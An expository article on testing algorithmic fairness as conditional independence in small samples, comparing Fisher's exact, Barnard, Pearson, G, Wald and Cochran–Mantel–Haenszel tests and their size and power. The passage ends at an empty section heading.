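# Testing fairness as conditional independence in small samples

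## Fairness stated as a hypothesis about a table of counts

A fairness audit is a statistical check on whether decisions about people depend on a protected attribute, such as sex, race or age band, that ought to play no part in them. The decisions may be a company's hires, a court's pretrial detentions, or the output of an algorithm that feeds into either. The auditor counts how many people in each group received each decision in a record of past cases, then compares the rates. Since the record is nearly always a sample, a gap between two groups can come from how the decisions are made or from chance in which cases were sampled. Statisticians use hypothesis tests to tell these apart, but the tests are unreliable when there are few cases.

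### Independence in a table of eight cells

A is a person's group, D is the decision about them, and Y is the true outcome, meaning what they actually went on to do. Suppose that halfway through a course, a college uses an algorithm to mark each student as on track (D = 1) or not (D = 0), and that every student later passes (Y = 1) or fails (Y = 0). With two groups, the table of counts has eight cells, one for each combination of A, D and Y. The counts here are invented.

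| True outcome | Decision | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | On track | 45 | 30 |
| Passed | Not on track | 15 | 10 |
| Failed | On track | 10 | 15 |
| Failed | Not on track | 30 | 45 |

We first treat these 200 students as the whole population, so the rates are exact. D and A are independent if men and women have the same chance of being marked on track: P(D = 1 | A = man) = P(D = 1 | A = woman). Knowing a student's sex would then not help predict the decision. D and A are not independent in this table, because the algorithm marked 55 of 100 men on track and 45 of 100 women, a disparity of 10 percentage points.

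Conditional independence is the same requirement applied separately within each level of a third variable. The cases that share one value of that variable, such as all the students who passed, form a stratum. Among students who passed, the algorithm had marked 45 of the 60 men and 30 of the 40 women as on track, which is 75% of each group. Among those who failed, it had marked 10 of 40 men and 15 of 60 women, or 25% of each group. The decision is therefore independent of sex within each stratum, and the whole 10-point disparity arises because more men than women passed.

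### The fairness criteria in this form

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical definitions of fairness, and the best known are statements of this kind. *Measuring Database Unfairness via Dependency Quantification Under Differential Privacy* (2026) defines a fairness criterion as an independence statement between a protected attribute and an outcome, with or without other attributes held fixed. How well the college's algorithm does depends on which definition the auditor picks.

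| Criterion | Statement | Men and women at the college |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | D independent of A | On track: 55% and 45%. Fails |
| Equalized odds | D independent of A given Y | On track among those who passed: 75% and 75%; among those who failed: 25% and 25%. Holds |
| Sufficiency | Y independent of A given D | Passed among those on track: 82% and 67%; among the rest: 33% and 18%. Fails |
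| Conditional parity | D independent of A given Z | Depends on the choice of Z |

Demographic parity, or statistical parity, is the simplest fairness criterion and has drawn the most criticism. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, repeat two older objections to it. A firm can satisfy it by choosing qualified people from one group and unqualified people from the other, provided it selects the same percentage of each group. And when the rate of the true outcome differs between groups, even a perfect predictor violates it. They proposed equalized odds instead, which a perfect predictor always satisfies. In the binary case, it requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups. They also proposed a weaker version, equal opportunity, which applies only to the stratum with the favourable outcome. In lending, people who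 would repay a loan should have the same chance of getting one regardless of group, and nothing is required about those who would default.

Sufficiency compares the outcomes of groups that received the same decision. Among students whom the algorithm marked on track, for example, the same share of men and women should have passed. Predictive parity requires this only for the favourable or flagged decision, while sufficiency requires it for both decisions. Sufficiency can still be a weak guarantee. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (2020) gives an example of dropout predictions that satisfy it and are plainly unfair.

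The choice between these criteria was at the centre of the dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States on their risk of reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, the developer, answered that the tool satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be right and that, in this population, one more or less forced the other. Write p for the share of a group that reoffends, PPV for the share of high-risk ratings that prove correct, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then, in every group,

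FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

If PPV is equal across groups and the base rate p is not, FPR and FNR cannot both be equal. In Chouldechova's data on 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black and 39% of white defendants reoffended. In the college table, the error rates are equal and the pass rates are 60% and 40%, so by the same equation the predictive values have to differ. An auditor therefore has to say which criterion they are testing before reporting that a system passed or failed "fairness".

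Conditional parity is the general form of equalized odds and demographic parity. *On conditional parity as a notion of non-discrimination in machine learning* (Ritov, Sun and Zhao, 2017) starts with an employee who claims that her firm treated her worse than men in the same position. By limiting the comparison to her position, she implicitly allows the firm to pay other positions differently. The variable that an auditor holds fixed, Z, therefore lists the permitted reasons for different treatment. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) calls these "legitimate" factors. In its example, the factor is prior convictions, and courts should detain Black and white defendants with the same number of convictions at equal rates. Using Y as Z gives equalized odds, and leaving Z empty gives demographic parity.

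Ritov and colleagues observe that if Z includes a close proxy for the group, such as the postcode in a segregated city, the criterion becomes vacuous, because the auditor has allowed decisions to depend on the variable through which the discrimination operates. Parity within strata does not imply parity overall, as the Berkeley admissions data of 1973 illustrate. The converse also fails, since a firm that promotes 60% of women and 40% of men in sales, and the opposite in engineering, has perfect demographic parity overall if each department employs 100 women and 100 men.

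### From a criterion to a test

All of these are statements about probabilities, but an auditor has counts. Hardt and colleagues argue that with binary variables and reasonably balanced groups, eight numbers describe everything relevant and samples can estimate them very accurately. They "will therefore ignore the effect of finite sample perturbations". That is a fair assumption for a credit bureau with a hundred thousand files, but not for an employer with 40 applicants.

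When sampling error matters, the usual step is to turn the fairness criterion into a null hypothesis that the stated independence holds exactly, with zero disparity in every stratum. Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, take this approach to demographic parity because the common alternative, comparing the observed disparity with a fixed threshold, treats a group of 10 the same as a group of 10,000. Under their definition, a system violates parity for a group when a test rejects the null hypothesis of zero disparity.

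*A Statistics Primer for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, 2026) gives an example in which a system selects 12 of 40 people (30%) in a smaller group and 80 of 200 (40%) in a larger one. The null hypothesis is that the two underlying selection rates are equal. To test it, the auditor needs a test statistic, a single number that measures how far the data lie from what the null predicts. The observed difference in selection rates, 10 percentage points, can serve as the statistic here.

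An auditor can estimate how often a fair system would produce a disparity that large by shuffling. The auditor writes each of the 240 decisions on a card, 92 of them "selected", deals 40 cards at random to the smaller group and the rest to the larger, and records the gap in selection rates. If group and decision are unrelated, the actual split is like one more random deal. After thousands of shuffles, the share with a gap of 10 points or more in either direction estimates the p-value, which is the probability of a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one if the null and every other assumption of the test were true. To test conditional independence, the auditor shuffles only within strata, so that a student who passed swaps group labels only with others who passed.

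A formula can replace the shuffling when the counts are large enough. Wang puts the standard error of the gap, its typical sampling fluctuation, at about 8 points. The observed gap is then 1.25 standard errors from zero. The p-value is about 0.21, meaning that roughly one fair system in five would show a gap at least this wide.

The p-value is calculated by assuming the system is fair, so it cannot be the probability that the system is fair, though people often read it that way. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, add that it depends on all the other assumptions behind the calculation, including that sampling was random and that results were not selected for presentation. A small p-value means the data would be unusual if all the assumptions were true, but it does not show which assumption is false.

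### Two errors and the control over each

The auditor needs a cut-off to turn a p-value into a verdict. This cut-off, called the level, is set in advance, usually at 5%, and is the maximum allowed chance of rejecting a true null. If the p-value is at or below the level, the auditor rejects the null and reports a disparity. Otherwise the system passes, as Wang's does with a p-value of 0.21.

Such a verdict can be wrong in two ways. The auditor may call a fair system unfair, which is a type I error, or miss an unfair one, which is a type II error. (These are errors of the audit, distinct from the false positives and false negatives of the algorithm under audit, which are part of the data.) The size of a test is its largest chance of a type I error across all fair systems. One fair system may select 10% of everybody and another 50%, and the chance of a type I error may differ between them. The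 level is the maximum chance of this error that the auditor intends to allow, and the test's actual size may be above or below it.

Power is the chance that the test rejects when a disparity of a stated size exists, so the chance of the second error, a miss, is one minus the power. An audit's power depends on the size of the disparity, so it can only be stated for a particular size, such as 5, 10 or 30 points. If the true rates in Wang's example were 30% and 40%, the power would be about 24% by the same normal approximation, and about three in four such audits would miss the 10-point disparity.

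The auditor can control the two errors to different degrees. A well-constructed test holds the first error near its ceiling whatever the number of cases. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) shows this in simulated cities where the decisions were fair by construction. A test with the right null flagged 4.4% of them with 400 observations, 5.2% with 800 and 5.0% with 1,600. But the test limits this error only for the null as written. When the null left out a legitimate factor that varied from place to place, the test flagged 11.0%, 16.4% and 21.4% of the same kind of fair city at those three sample sizes. The rate rose because this null was false, for a reason unrelated to fairness, and more data made that easier to detect.

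Choosing a 5% level sets no comparable ceiling on the second error, missing a real disparity. The chance of that error depends on the size of the disparity, the number of cases and how they divide between the groups, and the auditor of a past set of decisions can seldom change any of these. The choice of test also matters. In simulations with two groups, *FairTree* (2026) compared two ways of detecting that a model's prediction errors are worse for one group than for the other. At moderate effect sizes, a permutation test had almost no power, while the fluctuation test detected violations at a useful rate. Even a better test, however, is limited by the available cases.

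Ferrara and colleagues calculate how lopsided the decisions on a small group must be before a test at the 5% level rejects. If a system refuses half of all applicants, a group of 10 needs at least 9 refusals. A fair system, which refuses each of the 10 with probability one half, reaches 9 refusals about 1% of the time, so it passes 99 audits in 100. A system that refuses 70% of that group reaches 9 about 15% of the time, so it passes 85 in 100. If a system refuses 90% of all applicants, the group must have at least 35 members, all of them refused, before the test can reject for too many refusals. With few observations, fair and unfair systems both usually pass, yet a pass is easily mistaken for a finding of fairness, even in careful work. For example, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, write that a process is fair, in the purely observational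 sense, when the data hold too little evidence to reject conditional independence.

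## Tests on a single small table: attainable p-values, size and power

In one stratum, with two groups and two possible decisions, the data are four counts, the numbers of approvals and refusals in each group. If the stratum holds only six or eight people, only a few tables are possible, so a test can produce only a few p-values. A test at a fixed level is a list of the tables that lead to rejection, and adding or removing one table can change the test's size and power several-fold. Tests that agree in samples of a thousand can therefore disagree in a stratum this small.

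### Fisher's exact test

Suppose three men and three women apply, and the decision-maker approves all the men and none of the women. An auditor could shuffle the six decisions thousands of times, like the cards described earlier. Fisher's exact test, which R. A. Fisher published in the 1930s, instead counts every possible way to assign those decisions to the applicants.

The test fixes the table's margins (its row and column totals) at three men, three women, three approvals and three refusals. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six people get the approvals. If the decisions have nothing to do with sex, all 20 are equally likely.

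| Men approved | Women approved | Ways | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 45% |
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 45% |
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 5% |

In general, with n₁ people in the first group, n₂ in the second and m approvals in all, the probability that a of the approvals go to the first group is

C(n₁, a) × C(n₂, m − a) / C(n₁ + n₂, m),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of n. The p-value adds up the probabilities of the observed table and of every table at least as extreme. Here the observed table has probability 0.05 and its mirror image another 0.05, so p = 0.10.

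The only other p-value these margins allow is 1, for a split of two against one. Even the most lopsided outcome of six decisions is therefore not significant at the 5% level. Other approval totals have larger minimum p-values, such as 0.40 for two or four approvals. With three people per group, Fisher's test thus never rejects at this level, so its size and power are both zero, however biased the decision-maker is.

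When the groups differ in size, the tables no longer come in mirror-image pairs, and statisticians disagree about what "as extreme" means in the other direction. Most software adds up the probabilities of all tables that are no more probable than the observed one. Fisher and his colleague Frank Yates preferred to double the one-sided p-value. For 8 of 14 against 1 of 7, *Practical Valid Inferences for the Two-Sample Binomial Problem* (Fay and Hunsberger, 2019) reports 0.159 by the first rule, 0.157 by the second, and 0.087 by a third rule that is just as valid. The groups in the examples below are equal in size, so the first two rules agree.

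### Seven p-values for six decisions

Fisher's test is one of at least seven that an auditor might run on the three men and three women.

| Test | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|
| Fisher's exact test | 0.10 |
| Chi-squared with Yates correction | 0.10 |
| Fisher's test with mid-p | 0.05 |
| Barnard's unconditional test | 0.031 |
| Pearson's chi-squared | 0.014 |
| G (likelihood-ratio) test | 0.004 |
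| Wald test in logistic regression | Close to 1 |

The mid-p version of Fisher's test counts only half the probability of the observed table, plus all the probability of more extreme tables. The one-sided p-value falls from 0.05 to 0.025. Doubling it gives a two-sided value of 0.05, which equals the significance level, so the test rejects.

Barnard's test (1945) fixes the group sizes but lets the total number of approvals vary from sample to sample. If both groups have the same approval rate r, the chance of a complete split in one direction or the other is 2r³(1 − r)³. The auditor does not know r, so the test uses the value that makes this chance largest, r = 1/2, which gives a p-value of 2/64, or 0.031. On larger tables, the test also needs a statistic that ranks tables from least to most extreme, and "Barnard's test" now refers to a family of tests that use different rankings. Boschloo's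 test (1970), a member of this family, ranks tables by their Fisher p-values. It also gives 0.031 here.

Pearson's chi-squared test compares each count with the count expected under the null. With half of the six people approved, every cell has an expected count of 1.5. Each observed count differs from this by 1.5, so the statistic is 4 × 1.5²/1.5 = 6. Under the chi-squared distribution, which describes how the statistic behaves in large samples, the chance of a value of 6 or more is 1.4%. The true chance, by Barnard's calculation, can be as high as 3.1%, because with six decisions the statistic can take only a few values, while the chi-squared distribution is continuous. Fisher's 1925 rule of thumb was that no expected count should be below 5.

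Yates found in 1934 that the curve fits much better if every observed count is first moved half a unit towards its expected value. The statistic then becomes 4 × 1²/1.5 = 2.67, with a p-value of 0.10. The correction was meant to approximate Fisher's p-values without the labour of counting tables. It does so well even here, and therefore has the same low power as Fisher's test.

The G test compares how probable the data are under two models. The best-fitting model without restrictions sets the approval probability to one for men and zero for women, which makes the observed table certain. The best-fitting model under the null sets it to one half for everyone, which gives these six decisions a probability of 1/64. The test statistic is twice the logarithm of the ratio of these two probabilities, 2 ln 64 = 8.32. The chi-squared distribution then gives a p-value of 0.004, about an eighth of the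 p-value from Barnard's calculation for the same table.

Kim, Neykov and colleagues (2023), in *Conditional Independence Testing for Discrete Distributions*, object to the Pearson and G tests because the usual cut-offs come from a large-sample limit, which leaves the tests' error rates in finite samples in doubt. They propose tests that use different statistics and calculate p-values by shuffling, which controls the type I error at any sample size. An auditor could also shuffle with the Pearson or G statistic, but for these six decisions a complete set of shuffles with either one gives the same p-value as Fisher's test, 0.10.

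### Why the Wald test fails on a perfect split

Auditors who want to hold several variables fixed often use logistic regression, which models the log-odds of approval (the logarithm of the ratio of approvals to refusals). The coefficient for sex is the difference in log-odds between men and women. When all the men are approved and all the women are refused, this difference is infinite. Statisticians call this separation, because sex perfectly separates approvals from refusals.

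Because the best-fitting coefficient is infinite, the software raises it step by step, improving the fit slightly each time, until it reaches a stopping rule. The Wald test divides the coefficient by its standard error. For the six applicants, this ratio peaks at 1.62, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at 5%, and then declines because the standard error grows faster than the coefficient. If the software stops at a coefficient of 20, the standard error is about 121 and the p-value is 0.87. If it stops at 40, the standard error is about 18,000 and the p-value is 0.998. The regression output then appears to show no evidence of a disparity, even though the table is the most unequal possible.

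A milder form of the same problem arises without separation. Walter Hauck and Allan Donner showed in 1977 that the Wald statistic in logistic regression can fall as the estimated effect gets larger. Suppose two groups have 25 members each, and the first has 6 approvals. If the second has 23 approvals, the statistic is 4.12. It drops to 3.86 with 24 approvals and to nearly zero with 25. The Hauck–Donner effect matters most for large disparities, which are the most important ones for an audit to detect.

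A Wald test on the difference in rates errs in the opposite direction. The usual formula for the standard error of a gap multiplies each group's approval rate by its refusal rate, and here both products are zero. The standard error is therefore zero, the statistic infinite and the p-value 0. The two Wald tests thus give p-values at opposite extremes on the same table. Wang warns that Wald intervals perform poorly in small samples and near rates of 0 or 1, and that regressions on tiny subgroups are fragile. An auditor who has to use logistic regression can avoid the Wald test's failure under separation by taking the p-value from a likelihood-ratio test, whose statistic stays finite, although its small-sample error rate still needs checking.

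### Four against four

With one more person in each group, Fisher's test can reject. The table is then the same as in Fisher's best-known example, in which a woman said she could taste whether the milk or the tea was poured first. She tried eight cups, four of each kind. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so a perfect score has a one-sided p-value of 1/70.

The p-values of the most unequal tables with four men and four women are as follows. The Barnard test here ranks tables by Pearson's statistic.

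| Approvals in the two groups | Fisher | Barnard | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 0 | 0.029 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 4 and 1, or 3 and 0 | 0.14 | 0.070 | 0.028 |
| 4 and 2, or 2 and 0 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.10 |

At the 5% level, Fisher's test rejects only when one group has four approvals and the other has none. If both groups have an approval rate of one half, each of the 256 possible sequences of eight decisions is equally likely, and two of them give this split. The size of the test is therefore 2/256, or 0.8%, which is less than a sixth of the nominal 5%.

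As a result, Fisher's test has low power. Suppose the true approval rates are 80% for men and 20% for women. The chance that all four men are approved is 0.8⁴, or 41%, and the chance that all four women are refused is the same. Both happen 17% of the time, so the test misses this 60-point disparity in five audits out of six.

Pearson's test also rejects at 4 against 1 and at 3 against 0. With these true rates, each of those tables has the same 17% chance as the complete split, so the power is 50%. But for a fair decision-maker with an approval rate of one half, the test rejects in 18 of the 256 sequences, so its size is 7.0%, above the level. Barnard's test rejects only where Fisher's test does, because also rejecting at 4 against 1 and 3 against 0 would raise its size to 7.0%.

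So Barnard's test agrees with Pearson's on six people and with Fisher's on eight. The same calculation for other group sizes gives the following pairs of size and power, again for true rates of 80% and 20%.

| People per group | Fisher | Mid-p | Barnard | Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0% and 0% | 3.1% and 26% | 3.1% and 26% | 3.1% and 26% |
| 4 | 0.8% and 17% | 0.8% and 17% | 0.8% and 17% | 7.0% and 50% |
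| 5 | 2.1% and 38% | 2.1% and 38% | 2.1% and 38% | 6.2% and 51% |
| 10 | 1.3% and 64% | 4.2% and 81% | 4.2% and 81% | 4.2% and 81% |

With ten people per group, three of the four tests reject the same tables and have false positive rates below 5%. The rate for Fisher's test is still barely a quarter of that limit.

High power means little unless the test's size is also known. *The Likelihood Ratio Test and Full Bayesian Significance Test* (2016) compared tests on small tables like these and found the likelihood-ratio test the most powerful and Fisher's the least. But with five people per group, the likelihood-ratio (G) test with its usual chi-squared cut-off also rejects at 4 against 1, where its p-value is 0.0496 and that of Pearson's test is 0.058. Including that table raises the power from 51% to 68% and the size from 6.2% to 10.9%.

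A test can recover some of the lost power while keeping its size below 5%. In the four-against-four case, it could reject at 4 against 1 but not at 3 against 0. Its size would be 4.6% and its power 34%, twice that of Fisher's test. But the two tables describe the same result, since three approvals against none is also four refusals against one, so the verdict would depend on whether the auditor counted approvals or refusals. Breaking ties in the ranking of tables is a standard way to gain power, but Fay and Hunsberger argue that ties of this kind should be kept.

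Another option is to toss a weighted coin when the table falls just short of rejection. This raises the size of Fisher's test to exactly the nominal level, and the resulting test is in one formal sense the best available. For 1 of 6 against 7 of 9, at a one-sided level of 2.5%, it rejects 70.3% of the time. Fay and Hunsberger calculate that two auditors with the same data would then have a 41.7% chance of reaching opposite verdicts. Nobody recommends the test for practice.

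More data can even make a difference temporarily harder to detect. If a fifth woman applies to the employer with four men and four women, Fisher's test at a one-sided level of 2.5% still rejects only at a complete split, which is now less likely, so its power falls from 17% to 13%. Unconditional tests have the same defect. In an example from Fay and Hunsberger, one such test gives a p-value of 0.0496 when comparing 5 successes out of 9 with 7 out of 7. Adding an eighth person to the second group raises the p-value to 0.051 if that person is a success and 0.172 if not, so the result is no longer significant at the 5% level either way.

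### The dispute over fixing the margins

Statisticians have argued since the 1940s about whether Fisher's test is too conservative or the alternatives address the wrong question. The original example was a table in which all three people in the first group are approved and none of the three in the second. Barnard pointed out that if the two groups have the same approval rate, the probability of this table is at most 1/64, while Fisher's method gives a p-value of 1/20. Yates (1984), in *Tests of Significance for 2 × 2 Contingency Tables*, showed how the two figures are related. With an approval rate of one half, the probability of exactly three approvals among six people is 20/64. Given three approvals, the probability that they all go to the first group is 1/20. Multiplying the two gives 1/64, and the dispute is over whether the first factor should count as evidence.

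Yates held that it should not, because the total number of approvals carries almost no information about which group did better and mainly determines how sensitive the sample is. He illustrated this with a bet on two groups of five. If both have a success rate of one half, the first group gets at least three more successes than the second in 5.5% of samples. Given the total number of successes, the chance is 10.3% when the total is five, 8.3% when it is three or seven, 2.4% when it is four or six, and zero otherwise. A gambler who relied on the 5.5% average would therefore lose money to one who used the total. On this view, a p-value that averages over totals the auditor did not observe does not describe the auditor's sample.

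Barnard came to agree, and had withdrawn his test by 1949. In the discussion of Yates's paper, he compared the information in a table's totals, which Fisher's method discards, with the information in the split within the table. For the table of three against none, and a fairly strong alternative in which the odds of approval are about 7.4 times as high in one group as in the other, the split carries almost 14 times as much information as the totals.

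The case against fixing the margins is based on error rates. In 1978 Joseph Berkson published the true sizes of Fisher's test and the uncorrected Pearson test at a one-sided level of 5%, which Yates reproduces. When both groups had a true rate of one half, Fisher's test had a size of 2.1% at 10 per group, 2.1% at 20 and 2.9% at 50, while Pearson's had 5.8%, 4.2% and 4.5%. At 200 per group, Fisher's test reached only 4.0%. Berkson concluded that Fisher's test should not be used to compare groups of equal size. In his example trial, 30 of 35 patients recovered on a new treatment and 24 of 35 on the old one. Pearson's test gave a one-sided p-value of 0.044 and Fisher's gave 0.077.

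Yates thought the example showed a fault in fixed significance levels, not in Fisher's test. He considered a p-value of 0.077, about 1 in 13, far from negligible evidence, and he wanted analysts to report the p-value itself when the data are discrete. That answers Berkson for a scientist weighing evidence, but it helps less in an audit that must end in a pass or fail, because the auditor will still apply a cut-off and lose power.

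Later reviewers have mostly agreed with Berkson about power, but they prefer tests whose type I error rate stays within the nominal level. Lydersen, Fagerland and Laake (2009), in *Recommended tests for association in 2×2 tables*, argue that unconditional tests meet this requirement and are generally more powerful than Fisher's test in small to moderate samples. The gain comes from having more attainable p-values. Fisher's test fixes the total, which leaves only a few possible tables, whereas an unconditional test can use tables with any total to bring its error rate closer to the nominal level.

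The right p-value for an auditor depends partly on how the decisions were made. An employer with exactly three vacancies fixes the number of approvals in advance, as Fisher did by telling the tea taster that there were four cups of each kind. A fair employer choosing among three men and three women then hires all three men or all three women 10% of the time. Barnard's 3.1% does not apply, because it averages over numbers of hires that could not have occurred. If an algorithm instead compares each applicant's score with a set threshold, the number of approvals varies by chance, and Barnard's unconditional calculation does describe the error rate over repeated samples.

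### The case for and against mid-p

The mid-p method is a compromise between these positions. It keeps Fisher's fixed margins but gives up the guarantee that the test's size stays at or below the nominal level. Its advocates include Alan Agresti, who wrote a standard textbook on categorical data and regards Fisher's test as too conservative. One argument for the method is that, under a true null, a one-sided p-value from continuous data averages one half. Fisher's p-value averages more than that because the data are discrete, and the mid-p version averages exactly one half. The method is easy to compute, and Fay and Hunsberger note that it often comes close to an exact unconditional test. In the table of sizes and powers above, it matches Barnard's test in every row.

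The objection is that mid-p does not guarantee a type I error rate at or below the chosen level. With ten people per group and four approvals in all, mid-p rejects if all four go to the same group, and a fair decision-maker who approves four people produces that result 8.7% of the time. The test rejects less often at other totals, which brings its overall size down to 4.2%. Someone who accepts Yates's argument will regard 8.7% as the relevant figure and mid-p as too lenient, while someone who cares about the error rate over many audits will accept 4.2%. But the overall size can also exceed the level for some group sizes and approval rates, so Fay and Hunsberger recommend mid-p only where strict control of the type I error is not vital. Where strict control is vital and power matters, they suggest an unconditional test that ranks the tables by their mid-p values.

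### Power with 10 to 50 people per group

The most detailed recent comparison is by Baas, Racah and colleagues (2025), in *An integer programming-based approach to construct exact two-sample binomial tests*. They treat choosing a test as a packing problem, where each possible table is an item whose value is the power it adds and whose weight is the type I error it adds. A computer finds the set of tables with the greatest average power that keeps the size within the level at every common rate. They compared this test with the older ones at a one-sided level of 2.5%, and every test in the table below has a size within that level.

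| People in each group | True rates | Fisher | Boschloo | Barnard, Pearson ranking | Optimised test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | 20% and 80% | 63.5% | 80.5% | 80.5% | 80.5% |
| 25 and 25 | 20% and 58% | 74.0% | 79.6% | 79.6% | 80.7% |
| 50 and 50 | 30% and 58% | 77.0% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 81.0% |
| 50 and 50 | 1% and 15% | 63.7% | 75.9% | 80.0% | 81.1% |
| 40 and 10 | 65% and 99% | 50.9% | 73.0% | 51.2% | 80.6% |

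These true rates favour the optimised test, because Baas and colleagues chose them so that it would have 80% power. Averaging over all pairs of rates gives a fairer comparison. The optimised test's average power was higher than that of Fisher's test by 9.8 percentage points with 10 people per group, 4.7 with 25 and 3.1 with 50. Fisher's test did not have more power at any of the rates they checked.

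When the groups are equal in size, nearly all of the gain in power comes from replacing Fisher's test with an unconditional one, and the choice of unconditional test matters little. The choice matters more when the groups are unequal, as they usually are when the protected group is a minority. With 40 people in one group and 10 in the other, the Barnard test with Pearson's ranking had hardly more power than Fisher's in the last row of the table, while Boschloo's test had 22 points more. A refinement by Roger Berger and Dennis Boos recovers most of the missing power by searching for the worst case only among values of the common rate that are plausible given the data. It raises the power of the Pearson-ranked test in that row from 51% to 73%.

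Baas and colleagues advise against routine use of Fisher's test in small samples, except where the analysis rests on random assignment. In July 2026 they found the test in 25% to 30% of the two-sample analyses of categorical data on the registry ClinicalTrials.gov. Their optimised test takes up to about two hours to compute for 300 people. For larger samples they suggest mid-p if a type I error rate slightly above the significance level is tolerable.

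Valid tests can give very different p-values for the same small table. In a trial run by Merck, 131 of 132 people in one group and 140 of 148 in the other had no rash. Fisher's test gives a one-sided p-value of 0.027, just above the 2.5% level, and the optimised test gives 0.013. Baas and colleagues also tried variants of their method that define the best power differently. These variants all control the type I error, but their p-values for this trial ranged from 0.008 to 0.13. Each test keeps its error rate only if the analyst picks it before seeing the result. An auditor who tries several tests and reports the smallest p-value may exceed that rate, and one who reports the largest can make almost any small table pass the audit.

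An auditor using Fisher's test can also check whether it is able to reject at all before seeing which group received the approvals, because the smallest attainable p-value depends only on the table's margins. Yates proposed a similar check for ammunition tests, in which inspectors fired a few rounds from a new batch and a few standard rounds at the same armour plate. If nearly all the rounds penetrated, or nearly none, no split could be significant, and he wanted such results labelled "No verdict" instead of counted as a pass. With five rounds of each kind and a lenient one-sided cut-off of about 10%, this happens in 11% of tests when each round has a one-in-two chance of penetrating, and in 30% when the chance is one in three. With three people per group and the usual 5% level, no split can be significant.

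## How conditioning uses up the sample

The tests described so far compare two groups within a single stratum. Criteria such as equalized odds and conditional parity cover several strata at once, and an auditor who holds job, grade and years of experience fixed may have hundreds of strata. Separate tests would have very little power, so auditors usually combine the strata into one test. Even a combined test compares people only with others in the same stratum, so dividing the sample more finely leaves fewer comparisons.

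### The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test

The usual combined test for two groups and two decisions is the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel (CMH) test. William Cochran published one version in 1954, and Mantel and Haenszel (1959) published another for medical studies that compare patients with people who do not have the disease. Take a stratum of n people, m men and w women, in which the decision-maker approves a people and refuses r. If the decisions in this stratum have nothing to do with sex, every way of giving a approvals to n people is equally likely, as in Fisher's test. The number of men approved, x, then has

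expectation e = m × a / n and variance v = m × w × a × r / [n² × (n − 1)].

The auditor works out x − e and v for each stratum, adds up each of them over all the strata, and calculates

CMH = [Σ(x − e)]² / Σv.

Under the null hypothesis, this statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, however many strata there are. (The number of degrees of freedom equals the distribution's mean and is usually the number of separate comparisons behind the statistic.) The test rejects the null hypothesis at the 5% level when the statistic exceeds 3.84.

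Combining strata can reveal a pattern that is too weak to detect in any one of them. *Association In Three-Way Tables*, a set of University of Chicago lecture notes, has an example on lung cancer in non-smoking women in Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. In each country, more of the women with cancer had husbands who smoked than expected by chance, but Fisher's test gave p-values of 0.15, 0.58 and 0.10. The excesses add up to 17.3 women and their variances to 54.5. The total excess is therefore 2.34 standard errors, with a p-value of 0.02.

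The auditor adds the differences with their signs, so disparities in opposite directions cancel. The firm described earlier promotes 60% of women and 40% of men in sales, and the reverse in engineering, with 100 men and 100 women in each department. It promotes 10 fewer men than expected in sales and 10 more than expected in engineering. The CMH statistic is therefore zero, although both departments treat men and women differently.

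### Strata that contribute nothing

If a stratum has no women, every approval in it goes to a man. Then x = e and v = 0, so the stratum adds nothing to the top or bottom of the CMH formula. The same happens if the decision-maker approves everyone or refuses everyone. Only strata with both groups and both decisions, called informative strata, affect the result.

Small strata often fail this condition by chance. Write q for the share of applicants who are women and p for the share approved, and suppose the decisions are fair. A stratum of two people contains one man and one woman with probability 2q(1 − q), and one approval and one refusal with probability 2p(1 − p). The stratum is informative with probability

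2q(1 − q) × 2p(1 − p).

This is 25% when q and p are both 0.5, and about 3% when both are 0.1. The table shows the same calculation for larger strata, with 200 people in total.

| People per stratum | Number of strata | Informative if q = p = 0.5 | Informative if q = p = 0.1 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 25% | 3% | 50% |
| 4 | 50 | 77% | 12% | 75% |
| 10 | 20 | Over 99% | 42% | 90% |
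| 20 | 10 | Nearly 100% | 77% | 95% |

The last column compares Σv, which measures how much information the CMH test has, with its value when all 200 people are in one stratum. If q and p are the same everywhere, the expected value of v in a stratum of n people is (n − 1) × q(1 − q) × p(1 − p). Adding over K strata and N people gives

(N − K) × q(1 − q) × p(1 − p).

Each stratum thus uses up the equivalent of one case. In a sample of 200, 10 strata use up 10 cases, which hardly matters, while 100 strata use up half the sample. If each person is in a separate stratum, no information is left. The formula also separates two causes of weak audits. When q and p are both 0.1, the information is low mainly because there are few women and few approvals, and dividing the sample into pairs then halves that information.

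Stratifying real data usually loses more information than this, because men and women are not spread evenly over the strata. Mantel and Haenszel measured the information in a comparison of N₁ people with N₂ others as N₁N₂/(N₁ + N₂), and the researcher adds this up over the strata. Suppose an employer has 100 men and 100 women in two departments. If each department has 50 of each, the total is 25 + 25 = 50, the same as without the division. If one department has 95 men and 5 women and the other has the reverse, the total is only 9.5, a loss of about four fifths of the information.

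The auditor also cannot make up for a shortage of women by collecting more men. Five women and five men give 2.5 units of information, five women and 50 men give 4.5, and no number of men brings the total above 5. Mantel and Haenszel warned that their formula can mislead when the underlying rates vary greatly between strata, but an auditor can use it as a quick check before looking at any decisions.

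### Two people per stratum

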